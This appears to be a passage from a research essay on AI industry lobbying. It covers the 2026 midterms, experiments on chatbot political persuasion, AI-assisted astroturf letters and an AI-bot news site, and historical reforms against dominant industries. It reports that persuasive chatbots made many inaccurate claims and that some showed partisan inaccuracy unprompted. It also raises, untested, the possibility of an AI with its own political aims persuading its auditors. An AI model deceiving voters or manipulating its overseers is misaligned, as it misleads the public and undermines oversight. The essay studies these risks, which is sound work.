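*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, explains when business tends to win political fights. Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan changed their rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. Managers of large companies generally got the rules they wanted when voters were paying little attention. Politicians and journalists deferred to the managers' expertise, and politicians would have won few votes by mastering the subject. On issues that voters followed more closely, such as executive pay, politicians could gain by opposing business, and its lobbying had less effect.

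Leading the Future's advertising fits this account. Its first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas congressional candidate, did not mention AI directly and referred instead to "promoting American technology investment". Its attack on Bores, by contrast, drew attention to AI. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that a year of industry fundraising and campaigning had made AI a more visible issue for voters.

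In Texas, public opposition was enough to change what the governor said about data centres, but permitting is complicated, and changing what the state did took someone willing to check the permits. Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make Texas the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some, and Texas then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had attacked the pause as one "in name only".

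The midterm results for Congress are a poor test of Culpepper's theory. Few voters follow crypto policy, so if he is right, the crypto industry should have done better than the AI industry, but it also lost most of the competitive general election races it spent money on. The swing against Republicans could explain both industries' losses. The local votes on data centres are better evidence, since they carried no party label and passed in states as different as California and North Dakota.

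His theory also suggests that safeguards for human influence could be at risk even when the public is paying attention to AI, because a rule on who may vote the public's shares in an AI company, or on how an agency audits a model, is more like takeover law than like a noisy building down the road.

### Forty-one senators

Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said after the election that on AI, members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, replied in effect that this fear would not be enough, because AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

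Hunt's arithmetic is right for most legislation. Democrats will have 56 senators, so a bill they all support needs four of the 44 Republicans, and 41 senators can stop it. A small influence on each Republican can then matter a lot. If each has a 10% chance of supporting the bill and they decide independently, the bill gets its four votes about 65% of the time. If fear of a primary challenge or a wish to please donors cuts each senator's chance to 5%, the bill succeeds only 18% of the time. Real senators follow their leaders and one another, so the actual odds would differ, but a lobby does not need to persuade many senators to keep a bill below 60 votes.

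AI money would not necessarily be what held the 41 senators together. Many Republican senators oppose regulation on principle or follow Trump, who could also veto the bill. In September, Leading the Future announced $2 million for Senate candidates in Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota, all states that usually elect Republicans. Those senators might have voted the same way without the money. Several Republicans have also moved toward supporting regulation, and a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation has more than two dozen members, drawn from both parties.

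The 60-vote rule also works against Leading the Future, because the national rulebook it wants needs 60 votes too. Democrats can now block any version that limits how strict state rules can be. If neither side finds the votes, state laws stay in force, and the companies would have to fight them one state at a time. Democrats will hold 30 governorships from January, their first majority since 2011, and voters in many of the states where the companies would be fighting have just shown that they are paying attention.

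But a state cannot give every American a share in the largest AI companies or control the export of chips. Safeguards like these have to pass Congress, where 41 senators can block them.

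## Could AI systems tilt political persuasion and lobbying?

AI donors spent most of their money in the 2026 races on ordinary campaigning, such as advertisements, which can't answer a voter's questions. An AI system can argue with each voter individually, write to officials for a paying client, and in theory pursue a political aim nobody gave it. Researchers have run large experiments on AI conversations with voters, and reporters have documented campaigns that flooded officials with letters. There is much less evidence about AI systems with political aims of their own.

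### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to talk politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The chats covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A typical conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group. If the control group averaged 50, people who talked with the AI would average about 59, which does not mean that 9% of them changed their vote.

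Bigger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of roughly equal size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after their initial training. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

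Models told to supply plenty of facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

The chatbots often got facts wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims with an AI model that they had tested against professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the share was lower for the most persuasive settings. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when its instructions stressed information and 78% otherwise. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average chatbot.

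Inaccuracy itself did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, said in *Scientific American*'s *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a bot that has run out of good evidence "has to start grasping at straws".

### Chatbots in election campaigns

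In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Rand and other colleagues also tested chatbots on voters choosing between real candidates. More than 2,000 Americans rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris from 0 to 100, then chatted with a model that argued for one of them. According to Scientific American, the conversations moved people's ratings by a couple of points, which Rand called "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from video advertisements. The shifts were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the bots moved people towards the candidate they had liked less. Many participants still showed the effect a month later.

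The biggest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Most Americans already had a firm opinion of Trump, but fewer had thought about psychedelics. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that ordinary campaigning works better on ballot measures than in general elections. Few people have an opinion yet on who should vote the public's shares in an AI company, so opinion on safeguards may be easy to move in either direction.

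### Better than champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, comparing AI with people who had strong reasons to do well. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

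| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap, though the debaters' own results improved so little that the change could be chance. Among participants who initially opposed a statement, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with people.

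The AI won mostly because it wrote more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up.

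In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by about 7p per person, and the AI increased them by about 21p.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their views again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had any detectable effect on a new donation. In an earlier follow-up to the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so it seems that much of the loss happens within weeks. A conversation in March would do little to affect a vote in November, but one in the last week of a campaign could matter.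 Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

### People who are not listening

Participants in these experiments agreed to take part and were paid. The 2026 conversations about politics had a median length of 14 minutes, and most voters would not spend that long discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot.

If 1% of the voters a campaign targets agree to chat with its AI, and each shifts by 12.9 points, the average across all targeted voters moves by 0.13 points. A leaflet that moved its readers by 0.2 points would shift the average more if every targeted voter read it. The people who agree to chat are also likely to be unusually interested in politics, whereas in the *Nature* experiments the least informed were the easiest to persuade.

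A campaign could pay people to talk to an AI, as the researchers did. At £12 an hour, the rate in the 2026 experiments, a 14-minute chat would cost £2.80, and a million of them would cost £2.8 million. That is a small part of what either AI super PAC network spent on the midterms. But people might be more suspicious of the AI if they knew a lobby was paying them to talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive, but learning who paid for it could have a different effect.

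The limit on attention matters less for companies that already have an audience. Hundreds of millions of people choose to talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a small slant in a popular assistant could reach far more voters than a very persuasive campaign bot.

### Letters to legislators

Officials, unlike voters, have to pay some attention to what people send them. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether state legislators could tell letters written by AI from letters written by people. According to their account in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on them to write more. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators.

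Legislators replied to GPT-3's letters only about two percentage points less often than to the students' letters. On gun control and health policy, the reply rates were almost identical. One legislator became suspicious of a letter from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father. GPT-3 is an old model, and current models would rarely make that mistake. The experiment measured only replies, and a legislator who answers a letter politely may still vote the other way.

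People can fake public opinion without AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to change net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. An organised campaign against the rules submitted more than 8 million comments, and one college student who supported them used a script to submit 7 million of his own. The fraud was easy to spot because only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique. Language models can make every comment different, which removes that clue.

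### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Most items on the regulator's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules before the vote. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. CiviClick was hired by Matt Klink, a consultant and partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink would not say who paid for the campaign.

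According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, staff wrote to 172 of the people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who replied, two had sent the emails and three knew nothing about them. Five replies are too few to show how common this was. Even if they were a random sample, the share of people who had not sent their emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick said it had contacted more than half a million people in the region, so a 4% response rate would have been enough to produce 20,000 genuine emails. But one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

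After the newspaper's story was published, CiviClick's chief executive denied that AI had written the letters, though he said clients were using the AI tool in other campaigns. The case shows how a paid campaign can put thousands of names in front of a regulator, but it is not confirmed evidence of AI lobbying.

It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick's platform "made the ultimate difference", though he has a commercial interest in that claim. But Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the federal prosecutor for the area had threatened to sue if the board passed the rules, almost 40 local governments opposed them, and many speakers at the meeting were worried about the cost. Two of the seven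 members in the majority would have had to switch sides for the rules to pass.

California legislators have asked the state attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). Takemura describes similar complaints elsewhere. Ten people named as opponents of air rules in the San Francisco area said they had not sent the comments attributed to them. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails about a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them.

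Software that detects AI writing would not solve this problem. Kreps and Kriner put the accuracy of such detection at close to 90%, and at that rate a tool would misjudge about 2,000 of 20,000 comments. More importantly, regulators need to know whether the named person agreed to send a letter, and detecting AI doesn't settle that, because people can use AI to write letters they believe in or write letters themselves and send them under strangers' names. The Los Angeles regulator is considering a secure portal for comments, which could help, although every extra step also deters some real people.

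### A news site without reporters

AI-written material has also appeared on the industry's side of the debate over AI regulation. In early 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety rules, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" at a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Tyler Johnston, who works for an AI industry watchdog, investigated the site and concluded that Chen was almost certainly a bot. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) reports that a detection tool rated 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. The site's code also contained a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask.

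About 15% of the articles were about AI, and they tended to criticise Anthropic and states that regulate AI. Johnston linked the site to Leading the Future, the super PAC that wants light federal rules. The head of a public relations firm had written or shared two of the four posts on X that linked to the site. His firm lists the consultancy Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the super PAC. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* calls this "not a smoking gun". According to the newsletter Obsolete, Leading the Future said it had not known about the platform and did not use it, and mentioned a third-party vendor.

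Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) calls the site a "clumsy experiment" that failed. It had only four links on X, so it can hardly have changed public opinion. But a fake reporter can do harm even if no one reads its stories. One article reported that the site had contacted the clients of a video firm run by the AI safety campaigner John Sherman to ask whether they would keep working with him. A bot can send such messages to every client of every critic for almost nothing, and some clients may quietly leave.

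### AI systems with their own political aims

In all these cases, people chose the side that the AI or the software would argue for. The same is true of most of the AI "candidates", parties and representatives that *Synthetic political actors* examines in several countries. Early examples were often art projects or protests, while some recent ones have tried to contest elections or mobilise voters. An AI candidate may be a bad idea, but its political aims come from the people who put it forward.

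Nobody appears to have documented an AI system campaigning or lobbying against a law for purposes of its own. This is only modestly reassuring, because a letter from such a system would look the same as one from a system working for a client. Records would be better evidence if they showed that a system contacted officials or argued for a position without instructions, and continued after its operator told it to stop. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a system with the wrong aims could persuade its auditors, but they did not test this.

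An AI system can also affect politics without having any aims. In the *Nature* experiments, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others, although nobody had asked them to. If a widely used model argued less well for one side of a question about AI regulation, the effect on voters would be the same whether or not its developer intended it.

### Both sides have the tools

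AI could help poorer campaigns more than rich ones. A union or charity that can't afford professional canvassers may be able to afford a chatbot that is more persuasive than those canvassers. The chatbot doesn't need to run on the best model. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies, which raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. They trained the second model on 56,283 conversations, which would cost about £100,000 in participants' time at nine minutes each and £12 an hour.

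In the lobbying contest described earlier, a tool that doubled the effect of both sides' dollars would leave the odds unchanged. If the blockers had four times as much at stake and the tool doubled the effect of their dollars alone, reform's chance of winning would fall from 20% to 11%. So AI's effect on the odds depends on whether the blockers get something from it that the reformers can't.

AI companies decide which positions their models will argue for, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could give the companies political influence even if everyone had equal access to the models. According to Johnston, OpenAI's rules forbid customers to use its products for political campaigning or lobbying. OpenAI can change that rule, but a campaign group that relies on its products has to obey it or switch to another model. A group that wanted stricter rules on AI might still find another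 AI company willing to help.

AI-written letters may also hurt reformers when both sides use them. Legislators have treated letters as a sign of strong feeling because writing one takes effort. Kreps and Kriner expect officials to discount letters as AI makes them easier to produce, and to rely more on polls and public meetings. This would weaken groups that depend on having many committed supporters more than it would weaken donors, who can still get meetings. And if officials can't tell what the public wants, doing nothing is easiest, which helps anyone trying to stop a law.

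Existing experiments can't show whether opponents of safeguards will have a lasting advantage, because they compare AI with people, not one side's AI with the other's. A better test would use real disputes over proposed rules, give supporters and opponents equal budgets, let each side use the best AI it could get, and measure what voters thought and what officials did at least six months later. If opponents won most disputes, and kept winning after supporters switched to newer models, that would be strong evidence of a lasting advantage. If their lead disappeared each time supporters caught up, AI would be delaying safeguards but not preventing them.

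A cheaper test would be to have each company's assistant argue for and against a law that would restrict that company, and measure how much each argument changed people's views and how accurate it was. If one company's assistant made a weak case for the law, campaigners could use a competitor's. If every assistant did, including the freely available ones, campaigners would have no better one to use.

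## When have reforms passed against industries that were already dominant?

Even an industry with a lasting advantage in money and persuasion can lose to reformers. Parliament abolished slavery while some of its members owned slaves, and Congress eventually regulated railroads, electricity companies and cigarette makers that had defeated earlier attempts at regulation. If late reforms like these are common, people who want safeguards for human influence have less reason to hurry.

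### Paying the slaveholders

Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 but left more than 700,000 people enslaved in its Caribbean colonies. The slave owners, and the merchants and bankers who did business with them, formed a lobby called the West India Interest. *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33* (Taylor, 2020) describes dozens of MPs with a stake in slavery. The government's chief whip, whose job was to round up votes in the House of Commons, was also the leading agent for the colony of Demerara.

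With these allies, the lobby seldom had to win public arguments. When the MP Thomas Fowell Buxton proposed gradual abolition in 1823, George Canning, the leader of the Commons, got the House to adopt two resolutions that promised progress without requiring any action. In 1824 the government ordered better treatment of enslaved people in Trinidad, using measures the planters had drafted. Colonial assemblies resisted similar rules elsewhere.

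The lobby lost much of its protection between 1830 and 1832. A Whig government friendlier to abolition took office. At Christmas 1831 about 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose up, and ministers began to fear losing the Caribbean to civil war. Then the 1832 Reform Act, which the Swing riots had helped to bring about, eliminated most of the rotten boroughs, tiny constituencies where planters had installed their allies. More than 200 candidates who had pledged to support immediate abolition won seats in the election that followed (Baker, 2024, *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*).

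Parliament still paid the slaveholders £20 million, equal to 40% of government spending that year and about £25 for each person freed. The people they had enslaved got nothing, and most had to go on working for them without pay as "apprentices" until 1838. Bennett and Dawkins (2023), in *Planning for the Bicentenary of the Abolition of Slavery and African Emancipation*, report that people at the time valued the slaveholders' total compensation at about £47 million, more than half of which (£27 million) was unpaid labour.

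Historians disagree about why opponents of abolition in Britain could no longer block it. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its sugar colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that abolition had gone against Britain's economic interests, and after a decade of debate a reviewer in The New York Review of Books judged that he had undercut a vital part of Williams's case. In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) argue that industrialisation gave power to people who had different values and little money at stake in slavery.

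Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, gives the enslaved a larger part in abolition. For each of 192 English and Welsh boroughs, he counted the residents who owned slaves in colonies with large revolts between 1823 and 1832, then checked whether the borough had an MP who sided with the abolitionists in any of seven votes in the summer of 1833. Boroughs with more of these owners were more likely to have such an MP, and Leon-Ablan estimates that the revolts account for 37 to 43 of the boroughs that had one. He argues that a revolt made slaves a worse investment. In Jamaica, the price of slaves fell after a large revolt, while spending on soldiers and police rose. Owners who could not easily sell therefore had a reason to take the government's compensation, which he calls "a bailout in all but name".

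The study is an unfinished draft, and its estimates are imprecise. The estimate for people who owned slaves in St Vincent, where there was no large revolt in those years, is nearly as big as the one for Guyana, where there was. But if Leon-Ablan is right, enslaved people with no vote helped to change a law across an ocean because their owners' wealth depended on their work. Machines that could do the same work would have taken that leverage away.

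### Did the railroads want regulation?

In the late nineteenth century, many American merchants depended on a single railroad, which could charge monopoly prices. Some large customers got secret refunds called rebates. A group of independent oil producers got a bill against rebates into Congress in 1876, but Congress debated regulation for a decade without passing a law. States regulated the railroads until the Supreme Court ruled in the Wabash case of 1886 that they could not control rates on interstate journeys. That left nobody regulating those journeys, and Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act the next year with support from both parties.

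The railroads then had more success in court than in Congress. The Act required "just and reasonable" rates and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to police them, but it did not clearly let the agency set rates. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the ICC had no such power. By 1900, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Railroad Regulation*, most people regarded the agency as a failure.

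Railroads then raised their rates, which angered shippers and passengers, and President Theodore Roosevelt took up their cause. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the ICC set maximum rates after a hearing. Only three members of Congress voted against it. Congress set no standard for a reasonable rate, so the courts could still decide what the railroads were entitled to earn, according to *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)*.

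The historian Gabriel Kolko argued that railroad managers had wanted federal regulation because competition was pushing their prices down and a government agency could help hold them up. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian history sympathetic to this view, quotes a contemporary account in which managers generally favoured a "confederation of the railroads under governmental sanction and control". Another historian, Lee Benson, credited New York merchants instead. The University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act* names farm groups, merchants and some railroad managers as supporters, so both historians may be partly right.

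However, the 1887 Act banned pooling, an arrangement for sharing traffic among railroads, which many managers had hoped the government would approve. They seem to have wanted a law, but not this one. If Kolko is right, the 1887 Act hardly counts as a defeat for a dominant industry. The 1906 Act is a better example, because it gave the ICC a power that the railroads had fought in court for years to keep from it.

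### Fourteen thousand telegrams

American electricity companies in the 1920s built pyramids of holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. If half the shares are enough for control, someone with $12.5 million can control a $25 million holding company, which controls a $50 million one, which controls a $100 million power company. By 1932, according to the SEC Historical Society, three such groups controlled nearly half of the electricity generated in the United States. After the 1929 crash, 53 utility holding companies went into receivership or bankruptcy and another 23 defaulted on interest payments.

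In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt backed a bill with a clause, known as the "death sentence", that would have let the government abolish the largest holding companies. According to HistoryNet, the utility executive Wendell Willkie publicly led a five-week lobbying campaign against it. Another executive, Howard Hopson, spent $1 million fighting it, Time reported.

Thousands of telegrams protesting the clause also arrived in Congress. Senator Hugo Black of Alabama subpoenaed the telegraph office's records, and *Public Utilities Holding Company Act* reports that more than 14,000 telegrams had come from only eleven places. The utilities' lobbyists had paid for nearly all of them. The manager of a telegraph office in Warren, Pennsylvania, testified that a utility's representative had written 1,300 messages and signed them with names from the city directory (Papers Past's *Bogus Telegrams* reprints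 a news report from the time).

The emails against the Los Angeles heater rules in 2025 were a similar tactic. But Black's committee could demand the telegraph company's records, while the Los Angeles regulator wrote to some of the supposed senders and got few replies. An inquiry into AI-written letters would need the legal power to get the software company's records.

Black's investigation helped pass a holding company law that August and led to the first law requiring lobbyists to disclose their spending and aims. But the utilities' spending had helped persuade the House to weaken the "death sentence", and Roosevelt accepted a compromise.

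### Tobacco and the states

The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate cigarettes until 2009, and smoking killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year for much of that time.

State governments forced the first large concessions by suing the tobacco companies. In 1997 the two sides agreed that the industry would pay $368 billion and accept FDA regulation, but the deal needed an act of Congress, which did not pass. In 1998 they reached a smaller settlement that did not need Congress. According to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*, it was worth $200 billion and included no FDA regulation. The FDA had tried to regulate cigarettes under its existing powers, but the Supreme Court stopped it in 2000.

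A lawsuit avoids the stages in Congress where opponents can block a bill, so the states could succeed where bills had failed. But the settlement could not give a federal agency new powers, and it did not control how states used the money. The US health department, HHS, cites researchers who say the settlement's greatest disappointment was the lack of sustained funding for state programmes to reduce smoking.

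Members of Congress from both parties then introduced an FDA bill in successive Congresses. *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* describes it as an attempt to balance the interests of public health groups and Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) uses the company's internal documents to connect its support for regulation with its efforts to repair its public image. Philip Morris's competitors opposed the bill and complained that it would protect the company's lead in the market. The version that passed lets the FDA order companies to reduce the nicotine in cigarettes but not to remove it completely.

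Congress acted against the tobacco industry 45 years after the Surgeon General's report, with the support of the industry's largest company, Philip Morris. Nobody knows whether Congress would have passed a law that the company opposed, or what such a law would have contained.

### DuPont changes sides

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 two chemists suggested that these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It asked for a delay of two to three years for more research, and warned that the industries involved employed 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious danger.

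Consumers acted on CFCs before Congress did. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the household products company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in aerosols. Others followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC sales at risk, and federal agencies then restricted the use of CFCs in aerosols. The lost sales left American factories with too much capacity, so DuPont could not raise its prices and its CFC business became barely profitable.

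When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped set up a trade association to oppose them. The association had little to do because public interest had faded and, by 1983, scientists had cut their forecasts of ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Researchers still disagreed about its cause, but the discovery frightened the public and revived the demand for limits. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and in September the company endorsed international limits. The next year governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by about the end of the century.

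Besides the science, DuPont had a commercial reason to change its position. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, with less competition and higher profits. Nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal, so only governments could create the market. The substitutes were still affordable because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a tenfold price rise would add $18. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont had identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, so the substitute existed for most of the period in which DuPont opposed limits.

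DuPont also wanted to phase out CFCs over 20 to 30 years, while environmental groups wanted it done in ten. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman said the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after scientists reported that ozone had already fallen by up to 3% over populated areas of the United States and Europe, the company said it would stop making CFCs altogether, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Governments later tightened the treaty to require industrial countries to phase out CFCs by 1996.

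### A climate bill that failed

In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The bill had business support. The United States Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of companies and environmental groups, had worked on the plan, and its members expected the companies to bring Republican votes. In July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on finding enough votes.

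Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for and against the Waxman–Markey climate bill, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago's energy institute, EPIC. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used share prices to estimate how much each company stood to gain or lose from the bill, and compared this with its lobbying spending. They estimated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, as Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports. emLab, Meng's research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, puts the expected cost to society of that reduced chance at $60 billion, which implies the bill was worth about $460 billion.

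They also found that companies expecting to lose from the bill were better at lowering its chances than companies expecting to gain were at raising them. In the lobbying contest described earlier, a dollar has the same effect on either side. If opponents' dollars generally have more effect, the reformers' odds in that contest are too high.

On these estimates, the bill would still have had a 45% chance of failing without any lobbying. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* lists other obstacles: Senator Edward Kennedy's death cost the Democrats their 60th vote, President Obama dealt with health care first, and the Tea Party movement was growing. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol blames the reformers' strategy. According to Harvard Magazine's summary of her argument, *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), the reformers concentrated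 on deals between insiders while opponents filled town hall meetings with protesters. A writer at Grist objected that fossil fuel companies and their political allies deserved 60% of the blame, and the media another 30%. That split is only his opinion, but Skocpol's account does not explain what further campaigning could have offered senators from coal and oil states.

### What got reforms through

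The starting dates in the table are judgements, since people often suspected a harm long before they could prove it.

| Case | The industry's position | How it resisted | What helped reformers | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slavery | Dozens of MPs and the chief whip | Empty resolutions, and colonies that resisted reform | Revolts, a reformed Parliament, £20 million | 51 years, from the first campaign in 1787 to freedom in 1838 |
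| US railroads | The only carrier in many places | Lawsuits | Anger at higher rates | 30 years, from the 1876 bill to the 1906 Act |
| Utility holding companies | Three groups with nearly half of US electricity | Lobbying and faked telegrams | Bankruptcies and the telegram scandal | 6 years, from the crash to the 1935 Act |
| Tobacco | Large, profitable companies | Decades of lobbying and litigation | State lawsuits and Philip Morris's support | 45 years, from 1964 to 2009 |
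| CFCs | DuPont with over half of US capacity | Calls for more research and warnings about jobs | The ozone hole and profitable substitutes | 13 years, from 1974 to 1987 |
| US carbon pricing | Energy companies important to many states | Lobbying and advertising | A business alliance, which was not enough | No law |

Most of the industries that lost had already weakened. Many utility holding companies had gone bankrupt, and CFCs were earning DuPont very little. Smoking rates in the United States roughly halved between 1964 and 2009. The market value of slaves in Jamaica had fallen after the revolt there, although historians still argue about whether the sugar economy as a whole had weakened. The railroads are the clearest exception, because demand for their services was growing when Congress passed the Hepburn Act.

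Divisions within business helped in several cases. Oil producers and merchants fought the railroads, and DuPont and Philip Morris broke with some of their competitors. But companies also supported the climate bill, and it failed. A split seems to help most when the market leader changes sides and can expect to make money from the new rules. Meng and Rode found that companies expecting to gain were less effective than those with something to lose.

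Courts have both helped and hindered reform. State lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to pay, but the Supreme Court weakened railroad regulation in 1897 and stopped the FDA from regulating tobacco in 2000. The Wabash ruling struck down state railroad rules, which helped produce the 1887 federal law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. A ruling against state AI laws might likewise push Congress to act, though Congress took another 19 years to give the commission effective powers.

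Paying those who would lose from a reform can also weaken their resistance, whether or not they deserve the money. Meng and Rode suggest giving free permits to carefully chosen companies to make a future climate bill easier to pass. Sanders's fund, by contrast, would take its shares without payment. Buying the shares at market value would cost about $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year. Britain spent 40% of a year's government budget on compensating slaveholders.

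### Five successes are not a rate

These reforms are famous because they passed. Historians write far less about bills that died in committee, and even less about laws that nobody proposed because they seemed hopeless. A list of five successes could reflect a 50% success rate over ten similar attempts or a 10% rate over 50. Adding the failure of climate legislation to the list does not solve the problem, because it is also a famous case.

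An industry that has lost also looks weaker in hindsight. In 1826, few people would have predicted that the West India Interest would be defeated within seven years. To estimate how often dominant industries lose, a researcher would need to list industries by their size or political connections at a given date, before knowing the outcome, and then follow every serious attempt to regulate them. The five cases show that late reform is possible and suggest what has made it easier, but they don't show how often it happens.

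### Would the same things work on AI?

Some of the conditions that helped earlier reformers already exist for AI. AI companies disagree about regulation, states have passed laws on their own, and the Megaspeed scandal turned members of both parties against chip sales. But the AI industry is growing quickly, whereas most of the industries that lost to reformers were already in trouble.

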